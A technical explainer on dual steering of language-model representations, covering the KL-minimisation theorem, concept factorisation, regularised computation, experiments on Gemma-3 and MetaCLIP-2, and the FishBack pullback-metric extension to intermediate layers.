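Both terms of this sum have the same type. If we stretch the representation space and compensate in the unembedding vectors, φ and β transform in the same way, so the rule gives the same probabilities however the model stores its vectors. Euclidean steering lacks this property. But a rule with this property can still cause large side effects, so dual steering needs a further justification, which Park and colleagues give in their Theorem 3.1.

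### The nearest distribution with the required score

Suppose we want to change the probe's score from β·λ_0 to c. The representations with score c form a hyperplane, and many of them would change the rest of the output badly. Park and colleagues choose the one whose output distribution is nearest to the original:

minimise D(P_λ_0‖P_λ) over all λ with β·λ = c

With Euclidean distance in place of KL divergence, the solution would be Euclidean steering. With KL divergence, according to the first half of the theorem, the solution λ̂ is a point on the dual steering path:

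φ(λ̂) = φ(λ_0) + tβ for some number t

The proof uses the Bregman form of KL divergence, A(λ) − φ(λ_0)·λ plus a constant, whose gradient with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ_0). A step v stays on the hyperplane if β·v = 0, and at the minimum λ̂ no such step can lower the divergence. The gradient φ(λ̂) − φ(λ_0) must therefore be orthogonal to every such v, which means it is a multiple of β.

One can also work out how much worse the alternatives are. For any other λ on the hyperplane,

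D(P_λ_0‖P_λ) = D(P_λ_0‖P_λ̂) + D(P_λ̂‖P_λ)

When the three divergences are written out, the two sides differ by (φ(λ̂) − φ(λ_0))·(λ − λ̂). This equals tβ·(λ − λ̂), which is zero because λ and λ̂ have the same score. The identity is a version of Pythagoras' theorem, with divergences in place of squared lengths. Any other edit that reaches the same score disturbs the distribution more, by exactly the divergence of the dual-steered distribution from the one that edit produces.

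*An elementary introduction to information geometry* gives the general rule behind this result. A set that is flat in one of the two coordinate systems contains only one nearest point to a given distribution, if the divergence takes its arguments in the right order. In steering, the original distribution must be the first argument when the set is flat in λ and the second when it is flat in φ. Finding the nearest point in the φ case leads back to Euclidean steering.

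The theorem assumes that a minimum exists. For a finite vocabulary whose unembedding vectors do not all lie in one hyperplane, there always is one. The starting point φ(λ_0) lies strictly inside the convex hull of these vectors, so in every direction some item lies further out than φ(λ_0) does, and the divergence grows without limit as λ moves away. In principle, then, dual steering can reach any score, and the score rises steadily with t. (In practice there are numerical obstacles.)

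### Separating the concept from everything else

In the first half of the theorem, dual steering minimizes the whole change in the output, including the change in gender that we want. The second half concerns only the unwanted change, and it requires an assumption about how the concept fits into the distribution.

Park and colleagues call a distribution concept-factorisable if it has the form

P(y) = P^W(w) P^Z(z_i) when y is the member of pair i with W = w

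P(y) = P^Z(z_y) when y is neutral

The concept distribution P^W gives the probabilities of the base and target values. The off-target distribution P^Z has one item z_i for each pair and one item z_y for each neutral word. The two distributions can be drawn as a stack of blocks whose heights are the probabilities in P^Z. A single vertical line cuts all the pair blocks at the same place, and its position represents P^W. An ideal edit changes P^W but not P^Z, so it moves the line sideways without changing the height of any block.

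For example, the distribution

- father 0.36, mother 0.04
- brother 0.27, sister 0.03
- friend 0.30

factorises, because the female word has a tenth of the probability in both pairs. If "brother" and "sister" had 0.15 each, no single line could cut both blocks correctly. As Wang and colleagues prove, a distribution factorises exactly when all the pairs have the same log-odds. A model with only one pair, like the three-word model, always meets this condition.

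Now compare two factorisable distributions. For a word in a pair, the log of the ratio between its two probabilities is the log-ratio for the concept plus the log-ratio for the pair as a whole. For a neutral word only the second part exists. Averaging under the original distribution gives

D(P_λ_0‖P_λ) = S_0 × D(P^W_λ_0‖P^W_λ) + D(P^Z_λ_0‖P^Z_λ)

where S_0 is the total probability that the original distribution gives to the pairs. The first term is the on-target part of the divergence and the second is the off-target part.

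If the probe is accurate, every λ on the hyperplane has the same concept distribution. S_0 depends only on the starting point, so the on-target part is the same for every candidate. The candidate with the smallest total divergence therefore has the smallest off-target divergence, which is the second half of the theorem. With reverse KL, the weight on the first term would vary between candidates, so the argument would fail.

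Wang and colleagues split the off-target part further:

D(P^Z_λ_0‖P^Z_λ) = D_leak + S_0 D_pairs + (1 − S_0) D_neutral

D_leak measures the movement of probability between the pairs and the neutral words, D_pairs the movement among the pairs, and D_neutral the movement among the neutral words. The paper scores its experiments with D_neutral alone, and argues that this term dominates when the concept's words have little probability. It dominates only if the pairs' total probability also stays roughly constant. The three-word model has only one neutral word, so D_neutral is zero even when Euclidean steering raises the probability of "friend" from 0.20 to 0.953.

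### Moving probability within pairs

We can see more directly why adding β to φ should work. Suppose that in every pair the target word's vector equals the base word's vector plus β. If we move a total probability m from base words to their partners and leave all other probabilities unchanged, the average unembedding vector shifts by exactly mβ, because the moved probability now weights vectors that differ from the old ones by β. Dual steering with t = m makes the same shift in φ.

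In the three-word model, the probe is β = (2, 0) and φ starts at (−0.24, 0.20). The second coordinate of φ is the probability of "friend", and the probe's second coordinate is zero, so dual steering can't change that probability.

| t | Female share | father | mother | friend | λ | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | (−1.099, 2.015) | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | (0, −0.693) | 0.29 |
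| 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.20 | (1.099, −2.380) | 1.41 |

To raise the female share from 0.1 to 0.9, dual steering moves 0.64 of probability from "father" to "mother", so t = 0.64. The dual coordinate goes from (−0.24, 0.20) to (1.04, 0.20). λ moves by about (2.197, −4.394) along a curved path, since its second coordinate falls by 2.71 in the first half of the edit and by 1.69 in the second. "Father" would have no probability left at t = 0.72, so t approaches this limit as the score grows.

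Dual steering changes the output distribution by about 1.41 nats, all of it in the target concept. Euclidean steering to the same female share changes it by 1.95 nats more. By the Pythagorean identity, this excess equals the divergence of the dual-steered distribution from the Euclidean one.

### What the assumptions require of the vocabulary

The second half of the theorem combines two assumptions. The probe must give the concept's probability exactly, P(W = 1 given λ) = σ(β·λ + b), and the distribution must be concept-factorisable at λ_0 and everywhere on the hyperplane. Each sounds like a mild idealisation. Together they are very restrictive, as the following derivation shows. (It is not in Park and colleagues' paper, but it uses only their assumptions.)

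Let d_i be the target vector minus the base vector in pair i. The log-odds within the pair are d_i·λ. If the distribution factorises, every pair has the log-odds that the probe predicts, so

d_i·λ = β·λ + b

for λ_0 and for every λ on the hyperplane. The right-hand side is constant on the hyperplane, where it equals c + b. The left-hand side must therefore not change when λ moves along the hyperplane, so d_i has to be a multiple of β, say d_i = k_i β. Write c_0 for the starting score β·λ_0. The equation then gives

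k_i c = c + b and k_i c_0 = c_0 + b

Subtracting one equation from the other gives k_i (c − c_0) = c − c_0. If the edit changes the score, c differs from c_0, so k_i = 1 and b = 0. Every pair must therefore differ by β, and the probe can't have an offset.

This requires the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" to form an exact parallelogram, and the same goes for any other two pairs of the concept. Wang and colleagues note the converse, that factorisation holds if all pairs share the same difference vector.

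The linear representation hypothesis requires only that the differences be parallel, so their lengths may vary from pair to pair. In their 2023 paper, Park and colleagues found that even this weaker condition held only approximately in Llama 2.

Research on analogies gives another reason to doubt exact parallelograms. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, note that word-vector arithmetic often gives a point closest to one of the words in the question, and that the expected answer comes first only because testers exclude those words. In their study, people rated how well thousands of analogies preserved a relation. Parallelogram alignment in GloVe word vectors predicted the ratings with a coefficient of 0.193, compared with 0.033 to 0.094 for alignment in the internal vectors of four language models, computed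 for isolated words. Liu and colleagues conclude there is little evidence that these models represent the parallelogram internally.

That is only indirect evidence about dual steering, because it concerns hidden states, whereas the theorem depends on unembedding vectors. It also covers loose relations such as cause and effect, which do not define counterfactual pairs. Differences between, say, verb forms could still be fairly regular despite the poor prediction of human ratings.

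### When factorisation fails

The first half of the theorem holds without any of this because its proof uses only the softmax formula and the hyperplane. Whatever the pairs look like, dual steering still finds the nearest distribution with the chosen score, but the guarantee about the off-target part may no longer hold.

Dual steering is guaranteed to minimise the off-target divergence only if the differences are parallel to β, but they can have unequal lengths, so a strict parallelogram isn't needed. Suppose d_i = k_i β, where k_i varies between pairs. At a score of 2.197, a pair with k_i = 1 has a target share of 0.90 and a pair with k_i = 1.5 has a share of about 0.96, so the distribution doesn't factorise. For any two distributions, factorisable or not, merging the pairs splits the divergence into the off-target part and a sum over pairs, in which each pair's original probability multiplies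 the divergence within that pair. Each pair's log-odds are k_i c everywhere on the hyperplane, so this sum is the same for every candidate, and dual steering still minimises the off-target divergence.

Differences that are not parallel cause problems. Wang and colleagues point out that a distribution can factorise at one representation and stop doing so as soon as λ moves. A model with two word pairs illustrates this. Its word vectors are father (−1, 0), mother (1, 0), uncle (−1, 1) and aunt (1, 2), so the differences are (2, 0) and (2, 1). Steering starts at λ = (−1.099, 0), where both pairs have a female share of 0.1, and uses the probe (2, 0) until its score corresponds to 0.9.

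| | father | mother | uncle | aunt | Total KL | Off-target KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.050 | – | – |
| Euclidean steering | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 1.758 | 0 |
| dual steering | 0.070 | 0.633 | 0.044 | 0.253 | 1.670 | 0.090 |

Here Euclidean steering causes no off-target change, while dual steering raises the combined probability of "father" and "mother" from 0.50 to 0.70. The dual-steered distribution is still closer to the original overall because it changes the second pair less, to a female share of 0.85. This lowers the on-target divergence by 0.178 nats, which outweighs the 0.090 nats added off-target. When the on-target divergence varies across the hyperplane, minimising the total can produce a weaker edit with a side effect.

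I chose these vectors to produce a reversal, so the example doesn't show how often reversals occur. Park and colleagues argue that the difference between the two methods doesn't depend on factorisation, because it comes from how each method moves probability between the pairs and unrelated words. Only experiments can settle this claim about typical behaviour, and the probes in their own experiments do violate the factorisation assumption.

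### The best available edit may not be clean

The minimum off-target divergence can be above zero even when every assumption holds. For example, a model might have a single coordinate, with "father" at −1, "mother" at 1 and "friend" at 0. The only concept pair is "father" and "mother", and the probe β = 2 gives its log-odds exactly. Each probe score corresponds to only one representation, so the method has no alternatives to choose from. At a female share of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.692 for "father", 0.077 for "mother" and 0.231 for "friend". Steering to an even share gives each word a probability of one third. This raises "friend" by 0.10, and the off-target divergence is about 0.025 nats.

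The clean edit would be 0.385, 0.385 and 0.231. No λ produces it, because in this model the square of the probability of "friend" always equals the product of the other two probabilities. The dual-steered distribution has the same average vector as the clean edit, so of all the distributions the softmax can produce, it is the closest to the clean edit in forward KL. A language model has about a hundred times as many words as coordinates, so exact clean edits are probably unavailable in most contexts. The three-word model could make one only because three words in two dimensions can have any probabilities.

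Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, meet the same limit in a different problem. They add vectors to the representation just before the softmax to raise a reward, such as a score for response quality. If any distribution were allowed, the one with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence would come from multiplying each response's original probability by an exponential function of its reward and then rescaling. In general, no choice of steering vectors yields that distribution, so they look for the closest one that steering can reach. They measure closeness with reverse KL, which takes the two distributions in the opposite order from dual steering.

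The theorem also takes the probe as given. Suppose that in the three-word model a slightly wrong probe, (2, 0.25), replaces (2, 0). Dual steering then adds 0.25t to the probability of "friend". At t = 0.4 the probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. No distribution with the same score on that probe is closer to the original, but the score no longer measures gender alone.

Forward KL avoids the leakage that reverse KL rewards, but it penalizes introducing previously very unlikely words less. Raising one word's probability from 0.0001 to 0.02 and scaling the others down proportionally gives a forward KL of about 0.020 nats and a reverse KL of about 0.086 nats.

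## How is dual steering computed, and what did the tests show?

A few lines of algebra can turn a dual coordinate back into a representation when there are three words in two dimensions, but there is no such formula for 262,000 tokens. The point φ(λ_0) + tβ may also lie outside the convex hull of the unembedding vectors, in which case no representation corresponds to it. Park and colleagues avoid both problems by taking many short steps in λ, each chosen so that φ moves along β. Every λ gives a valid distribution, so the path stays inside the hull.

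### One step at a time

A short step δ changes φ by about Hδ. To move φ along β, the step must therefore point along the vector v that solves Hv = β. The algorithm solves a slightly altered version of this equation:

1. Compute H, the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current probabilities.
2. Solve (H + αI)v = β, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number.
3. Replace λ with λ + ηv/‖v‖, which is a step of fixed length η in the direction of v.
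4. Return to step 1.

At the starting point in the three-word model, H has rows (1.5424, 0.448) and (0.448, 0.16), and β is (2, 0). Without α, the solution is v ≈ (6.94, −19.44). A step of length 0.1 in this direction moves λ from (−1.099, 2.015) to about (−1.065, 1.921). "Father" falls from 0.720 to 0.715, "mother" rises from 0.080 to 0.085, and "friend" stays at 0.200. A Euclidean step of the same length would raise "friend" to 0.248.

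The algorithm has to recompute H because the right direction changes as we steer. If we kept following the first v until "mother" was nine times as likely as "father", the probability of "friend" would fall from 0.20 to about 0.04.

### What α does when the model is confident

Without α, the method often fails. When a few words have nearly all the probability, as in the earlier context with only "father" and "uncle", φ is very close to the boundary of the convex hull and H is nearly degenerate. Hv = β may then have no solution at the computer's precision.

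Adding α to the diagonal makes the matrix invertible. The eigenvectors of H are the directions that H only stretches, each by a factor h, its eigenvalue. Solving the equation divides the component of β along each eigenvector by h + α. Where h is much larger than α, the result is almost the same as in exact dual steering. Where h is much smaller, the divisor is close to α, so those components keep nearly the same proportions to each other as in β. If β lies entirely in directions where h is zero, v is β/α and the step is exactly Euclidean.

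Park and colleagues describe the effect as a nudge toward higher-entropy distributions. The nudge gives the missing words some probability, which increases the variance of the concept, so H can measure the direction again.

For the three-word model, the table shows the size of the effect as the amount of probability "friend" gains for each unit "mother" gains at the very start of the path. It uses α = 0.005, as Park and colleagues did.

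| Starting probabilities (father, mother, friend) | Exact dual steering | Dual steering with α = 0.005 | Euclidean steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72, 0.08, 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

From the confident start, then, the regularised method begins almost as badly as Euclidean steering. It recovers later, as the other words gain probability.

We can also work out where the whole path leads. (Park and colleagues do not give this result, but it follows from their update.) Each short step satisfies (H + αI)δ = εβ for some small ε, and Hδ is the change in φ. Adding up many such steps gives

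φ(λ) + αλ = φ(λ_0) + αλ_0 + tβ

By the same reasoning as in the proof of the theorem on dual steering, this λ minimises

D(P_λ_0‖P_λ) + (α/2)‖λ − λ_0‖²

among all representations with the same score on the probe. The regularised method is therefore a compromise. It minimises the KL divergence plus a penalty on Euclidean distance, and a very large α would turn it into Euclidean steering.

With α = 0.005, the compromise is mild in the toy model. When the female share reaches 0.9, the probability of "friend" has risen from 0.20 to 0.221 for the first starting point in the table, and from 0.001 to about 0.039 for the second. Euclidean steering raises it to 0.953 and 0.988, respectively.

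The penalty makes dual steering depend on units again. If we double every representation and halve every unembedding vector, the outputs stay the same but H shrinks to a quarter, so the same α is four times as large relative to H. Wang and colleagues prove that the regularised solution rescales correctly if α is a fixed multiple of a typical eigenvalue of H, and they use the median positive one. Their proof covers uniform rescaling but not a stretch of some coordinates relative to others. They also bound the error that α introduces, which is small only if α is small compared with the smallest positive eigenvalue. Park and colleagues instead tuned α and chose 0.005 for both of their models.

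### Making the steps affordable

Computing H in full takes on the order of kd² operations, where k is the number of tokens, and solving the equation takes on the order of d³. With k about 262,000 and d about 2,000, each step takes roughly a trillion operations for each steered context.

Park and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating the covariance from only the K = 20,000 most probable tokens, chosen again at each step. The other tokens have so little probability that leaving them out hardly changes the matrix. At every point they checked along a steering path, the shortened matrix matched the full one to four decimal places.

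They also solve the equation only approximately, using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the product of H with a given vector x. One can compute this product without writing H down, because it is a weighted sum of the unembedding vectors. Each token's weight is its probability times the difference between the inner product of x with γ_y and the probability-weighted average of these inner products. Computing the sum takes on the order of Kd operations. The method starts with a rough guess at v and improves it repeatedly, each time in a new direction chosen not to undo earlier progress.

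About n = 20 iterations are enough, which reduces the computation per step to the order of nKd, or 800 million operations. That is about 1,300 times fewer than before, ignoring constant factors. Such a small number of iterations is plausible because, in exact arithmetic, conjugate gradients need no more iterations than the matrix has distinct eigenvalues. A confident softmax makes H nearly singular, with only a few eigenvalues that differ noticeably from zero. Adding αI moves the rest to about α, so the regularised matrix has few clearly distinct eigenvalues and the equation is quick to solve.

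Euclidean steering needs none of this work, since it adds the same vector every time.

### Texts, word pairs and pictures

For text, Park and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B, an open language model from Google. To build counterfactual pairs, they took contexts that usually precede a verb, such as "I don't want to", and collected the tokens that the model might produce next. They then had the language model Claude identify each verb's base form and supply the matching forms, which produced more than 300 pairs. The concepts they name are three English verb inflections (third person, "-ing" form and past tense) and English ⇒ French.

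The list omits some rare words, and Park and colleagues consider these omissions unimportant. But any omission would make a good edit look worse. If "maintain" and "maintains" were missing, both would be treated as neutral words, and moving probability from one to the other would be counted as a side effect.

To get contexts, Park and colleagues sampled 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web text, and took the representation at each of the first 256 tokens. They kept a context only if its three most probable next tokens all belonged to the base group of a concept, or all to the target group, and together had a probability of at least 0.7. They used some of these contexts to construct the probes and the rest for testing.

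Few contexts pass such a filter. Wang and colleagues applied the same thresholds to C4 with three other language models and three verb concepts, and accepted one context for every 115 to 330 texts they scanned, roughly.

Park and colleagues ran the picture tests on MetaCLIP-2, a successor to CLIP. They computed λ from captions and the γ_y from pictures, using the temperature from the end of training. One set of pictures came from COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The other showed coloured shapes and came from an image generator, and a manual check of random samples found no errors. Shapes are easy to pair for a concept such as circles ⇒ triangles, where a picture of red circles and yellow squares pairs with one of red triangles and yellow squares. Other concepts were yellow ⇒ green, dog ⇒ cat and carrot ⇒ broccoli.

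Neither steering method keeps λ at the fixed length that CLIP's caption vectors have, so a steered vector generally doesn't correspond to any caption.

### Two probes, each added in two places

The theory describes a probe fitted by logistic regression, but the experiments used two mean differences, the primal one from earlier and a dual one that averages φ instead of λ. Both separated the two groups of test contexts well. Park and colleagues then steered each test context with the base value along both vectors, once by adding to λ and once by adding to φ.

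The dual mean difference is the better match for dual steering, because a difference between two values of φ has the same type as a probe. For example, the starting context in the three-word model has a mirror image in which "father" has probability 0.08 and "mother" 0.72. The difference in φ between the two contexts is (1.28, 0), which is parallel to the exact probe (2, 0). The difference in λ is about (2.20, −4.39), which is not parallel to the probe.

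Adding the second vector to λ works well, as an earlier section showed. Adding it to φ is a type mismatch in the other direction, and it works badly in the toy model. The second coordinate of φ is the probability of "friend", so moving φ along (1, −2) lowers that probability from 0.20. It reaches zero when "mother" has only 0.43 and "father" still has 0.57. The toy model therefore gives no reason to expect dual steering along the primal mean difference to work well, yet Park and colleagues report that it preserved the off-target distribution better than Euclidean steering along the same vector. The argument about types explains their results with the dual mean difference more easily than it explains this one.

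### How the tests measured side effects

Park and colleagues measured success by the concept probability, which is the total probability of the target words divided by the total probability of all the words in the pairs. They stopped steering when it first reached 0.9999, because beyond that point both methods usually collapse the distribution onto a single token.

They tracked side effects with three measures:

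- **The pair total** is the combined probability of all the counterfactual pairs. It should stay constant, and a fall means that probability has leaked to neutral items.
- **The off-target KL divergence** compares the distribution before and after steering, with each pair merged into one item.
- **The rank difference** compares the order of the merged items. For each item, it takes the change in 1/rank and weights it by the item's original probability.

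In the three-word model, Euclidean steering to a female share of 0.9 lowers the pair total from 0.80 to 0.05 and produces an off-target divergence of 1.95 nats. "Parent" and "friend" also swap ranks, so each item's 1/rank changes by one half and the rank difference is 0.5. Exact dual steering keeps the pair total at 0.80, with zero off-target divergence and zero rank difference.

The KL divergence and the rank difference can disagree. If the off-target probabilities of two items change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the divergence is about 0.0008 nats, but the rank difference is 0.5. If they change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.51 and 0.49, the divergence is 0.62 nats and the rank difference is zero. The rank measure is useful when it matters which item comes first, for example when a program always picks the most probable token. Otherwise it can exaggerate small changes between items with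 nearly equal probabilities.

Park and colleagues plotted each measure against the concept probability. This makes the comparison fair, because steps of the same length change that probability by different amounts in the two methods.

### What the curves show

Euclidean and dual steering both raised the concept probability to nearly one. The main comparison used the dual mean difference for English ⇒ French, yellow ⇒ green and carrot ⇒ broccoli. As the concept probability approached one, Euclidean steering increasingly distorted the off-target distribution, while dual steering kept it much more stable on all three measures. Park and colleagues report that dual steering also preserved this distribution better for their other concepts and with both mean differences.

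An example with pictures, which steers the caption "a photo of one cat" from cat to dog, shows how the distortion arises. Partway through Euclidean steering, the most probable picture showed both a cat and a dog. That picture is neutral, so its probability should not have changed. Dual steering moved probability from the picture of a cat to the picture of a dog, and from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle. The Euclidean result resembles the black-and-white dog that primal interpolation favoured.

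To check whether the algorithm moves φ along β, Park and colleagues also measured the cosine of the angle between each step in φ and the probe. For dual steering, the cosine began fairly low, rose over the first steps, and fell again near the end. The cosine stayed lower for Euclidean steering. One would expect the low start from α in confident contexts, which the filter had selected. At the end, φ approaches the boundary of the hull again and slides along it.

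The plots show average results over test contexts as curves, with shading for the standard error. They support a claim about which method did better on average, but not a statement such as "dual steering halves the side effects". The standard error measures how precisely the average is known, not how often Euclidean steering did better in individual contexts.

### A stronger Euclidean baseline

The gap between Euclidean and dual steering depends on the vector. With the primal mean difference, which often keeps the pair total steady, Park and colleagues found that Euclidean steering had a low off-target KL divergence on several concepts, though dual steering still did better on the rank difference.

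The primal mean difference is close to what people already use, since contrastive activation addition, a popular steering method, adds a difference of class means to an internal vector. In the main comparison, Euclidean steering instead adds a difference of φ values to λ, which nobody would ordinarily do. The large gap there confirms that adding a vector of the wrong type is harmful. A better test of the practical benefit of changing methods is to compare dual steering along the dual mean difference with Euclidean steering along the primal one. That gap seems to be smaller, at least in KL divergence.

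The filter may have helped Euclidean steering too, because it accepted only contexts that gave the counterfactual pairs at least 0.7 of the probability. The difference between dual and Euclidean steering might be larger in contexts where probability can leak to more neutral words. But a successful edit is also harder to define in those contexts. If the next word is most likely "the", for example, there is little reason to steer the tense of a verb.

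### The probe assumption fails in a predictable direction

The guarantee about side effects assumes that all representations with the same probe score have the same concept probability. Park and colleagues tested this by comparing dual-steered representations with representations from real test contexts. At a given score, the steered ones typically had a lower concept probability, so the assumption is false for these probes.

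The error is in the same direction as in the previous section's two-pair example, where dual steering reached the required score with a weaker edit because the weaker edit changed the output less. A probe that is accurate on natural text can still be inaccurate on the representations that an optimiser selects.

The theorem compares representations with equal scores, while the curves compare them at equal concept probabilities, so the curves do not test the theorem directly. The two comparisons are the same only if the probe is exact. Dual steering has to push the score further to reach a given concept probability, and the theorem does not guarantee that the extra push has no side effects. Dual steering still did better on average, which is separate evidence in its favour. Park and colleagues warn that with a poor enough probe, it could both fail to raise the concept's probability and cause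 more distortion.

### What the tests did not compare

On the paper's conference page, Park and colleagues describe dual steering as consistently better than standard approaches "across a wide range of concepts". The concepts cover both text and pictures, but all of them have clear counterfactual pairs. None resembles truthfulness, refusal or sycophancy, which are among the behaviours people most want to steer but have no list of word pairs from which to compute the three measures.

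The tests also compare dual steering only with Euclidean steering. People often change a language model's output by prompting or fine-tuning it instead, as Wu, Arora and colleagues note in *AxBench*, a benchmark they built because the field had no way to compare steering techniques directly. Park and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that methods based on linear representations have usually not been competitive with fine-tuning, but they did not test whether dual steering narrows the gap. A comparison with prompting would be fairly simple for the verb concepts, since one could add an instruction to use the third person and compute the same three measures on the new distribution.

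Each test also edits the last vector before the softmax, so it measures changes in the probabilities for a single next token, or for the pictures that match one caption. The tests don't measure how steering would affect the text that a model goes on to write.

Park and colleagues have released their code. The closest thing to an independent replication is by Wang and colleagues, who used the same kind of word pairs and the same filter on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. But they steered at earlier layers and did not rerun dual steering on the final representation, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the original curves.

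Their measure of side effects, D_neutral, also misses the leak of probability between pairs and neutral words. That leak was the main fault of Euclidean steering in the original experiments. They justified using D_neutral by arguing that the concept's words have little probability, yet their filter accepts a context only if three of those words have a combined probability of at least 0.7. D_neutral then has a weight of at most 0.3 in the off-target divergence.

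## Does the method carry over to intermediate layers?

Dual steering changes λ, the last vector before the softmax, but people usually steer much earlier in the network. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, added mean differences at every layer of four chat models to find which layer changed behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal the most. The best layers were about 35–52% of the way through the network in three of the models and 63–70% in Qwen2.5. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), however, reports models from the Gemma and OLMo families in which mean differences worked only at late layers, where the concept already lined up with the output.

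An intermediate vector doesn't enter the softmax, so it has no dual coordinate of its own. But the later layers compute λ from it, so we can still judge a change to it by how the output changes.

### Carrying the metric back

Let h be the vector at the chosen layer, and let λ = f(h), where f stands for all the later layers with the rest of the text held fixed. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of λ with respect to h, so a small step δ in h changes λ by about Jδ. Putting this into the local formula for KL divergence gives

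D ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric. It measures a step in the earlier layer by its effect on the final probabilities. The probe needs the same treatment. The step changes the score β·λ by about β·Jδ, which equals q·δ with

q = Jᵀβ

The pulled-back probe q is the gradient of the score with respect to h. Now we ask for the step that changes the score by a chosen amount ρ at the lowest cost ½ δᵀGδ. As in the proof for dual steering, no step v with q·v = 0 can lower the cost at the minimum, so Gδ must be a multiple of q. This gives

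δ* = ρ G⁻¹q / (q·G⁻¹q)

Wang and colleagues prove this and a local version of Pythagoras' theorem: the squared G-length of any other step with the same effect on the score exceeds that of δ* by the squared G-length of the difference between the two steps. Optimisation researchers call G⁻¹q the natural gradient and have long used it to train networks. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses the same pulled-back metric for diffusion language models, which produce text by refining it over many steps.

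The link to dual steering is close. If J is invertible, the least-cost step moves λ by

Jδ* = J(JᵀHJ)⁻¹Jᵀβ × constant = H⁻¹β × constant

which is the dual steering step. In the ideal case, then, it makes no difference where we intervene. With very small steps, and J and H recomputed after each one, the output follows the dual steering path from any layer. (This follows directly from the definitions.) Real networks depart from the ideal in several ways. The steps are finite, G is nearly degenerate, and the normalisation that most transformers apply before the softmax removes a dimension or two, so J is not fully invertible. The guarantee for δ* therefore covers only small steps, whereas Park and colleagues' theorem also covers large ones.

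Euclidean steering, by contrast, depends on the layer. Adding a multiple of q to h moves λ along JJᵀβ, and JJᵀ can be almost anything. In the three-word model with β = (2, 0), suppose the later layers compute λ = Jh. If J has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), adding q moves λ along (1, 2). Raising the female share from 0.1 to 0.9 then raises the probability of "friend" from 0.20 to 0.999, which is worse than the 0.953 from Euclidean steering at the output. If the second row is (−2, 1) instead, λ moves along (1, −2) and "friend" ends at 0.20. The least-cost steps keep "friend" at 0.20 in both cases.

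### Damping and computation

As at the output, G is too close to degenerate to invert safely, so the practical step uses (G + αI)⁻¹q. Rewriting this in terms of λ shows what the damping does. The output moves along

(H + α(JJᵀ)⁻¹)⁻¹β

For small α this is the dual steering direction, and for large α it becomes JJᵀβ, the direction of Euclidean steering at the earlier layer. Picozzi proves that, in the damped metric, the advantage over Euclidean steering never increases with α and eventually disappears.

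The damping term also makes the result depend partly on the choice of coordinates again. Picozzi changed the coordinates of the last vector in a 410-million-parameter model and solved the problem again. When he transformed the damping matrix along with everything else, he recovered the original direction to about twelve decimal places. When he instead used an identity matrix for damping in the new coordinates, the median relative error in the direction was 1.23, so the direction was largely different.

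A model with 8 billion parameters has 4,096 coordinates per layer, and computing J in full at every step would take thousands of passes through the later layers. Wang and colleagues instead multiply vectors by G without forming J or G, using two partial forward passes and one backward pass for each product. From 140 such products, they estimate the 50 directions in which G is largest. They do this once per context and keep J fixed for the 30 steering steps, updating only H and q. Recomputing J at every step took about 30 times as much computation and was less accurate, because the estimation errors outweighed the benefit.

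### FishBack on three language models

Wang and colleagues combined these steps into a method called FishBack. They tested it on GPT-2 Small at layers 3, 6, 9 and 11, on Llama-3-8B at layers 8, 16 and 24, and on Qwen3-8B at layers 6, 18 and 27. The concepts were three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". They used 50 contexts per concept for GPT-2 and Llama, and 100 for Qwen.

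Wang and colleagues compared every method's side effects at concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Steering proceeds in discrete steps, so they searched between the two nearest steps for the point that hit each target exactly. The table gives the median ratio of another method's off-target KL divergence to FishBack's, so a value of 2 means the other method caused twice as much off-target divergence. The table covers all four layers of GPT-2 but only the early and middle layers of the larger models.

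| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference of class means) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (difference of one pair of prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (directions from probes on attention heads) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT (a small trained edit) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (a fitted affine map) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| the best of these five in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
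| FishBack with G replaced by the identity | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The comparison in the last row matters most for the theory, because it changes only the metric and keeps q, the iteration and the calibration the same. It suggests that the metric accounts for a fairly modest gain on GPT-2. Results also varied a lot between cases: FishBack did better than CAA in 69% of cases on GPT-2, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.81 to 3.03.

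The ratios include only cases in which both methods reached the target, and in many cases at least one did not. ActAdd reached 13% of its targets at layer 3 of GPT-2, so its ratio there covers only the few cases in which it worked. On Qwen, the identity-matrix version reached only 23–36% of targets, compared with 68–75% for FishBack, so the figure of 2.45 comes from a selected minority of contexts.

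To test whether the Jacobian is needed, Wang and colleagues also applied the output metric H, which is defined for λ, directly to h at the earlier layers without pulling it back. On the two larger models, H did about as well as the identity matrix, and on GPT-2 it did worse at three of the four layers. The pullback metric beat H by median factors of 1.35 to 2.72 on GPT-2 and 1.41 to 3.56 on Qwen. It also did better on Llama, but not significantly.

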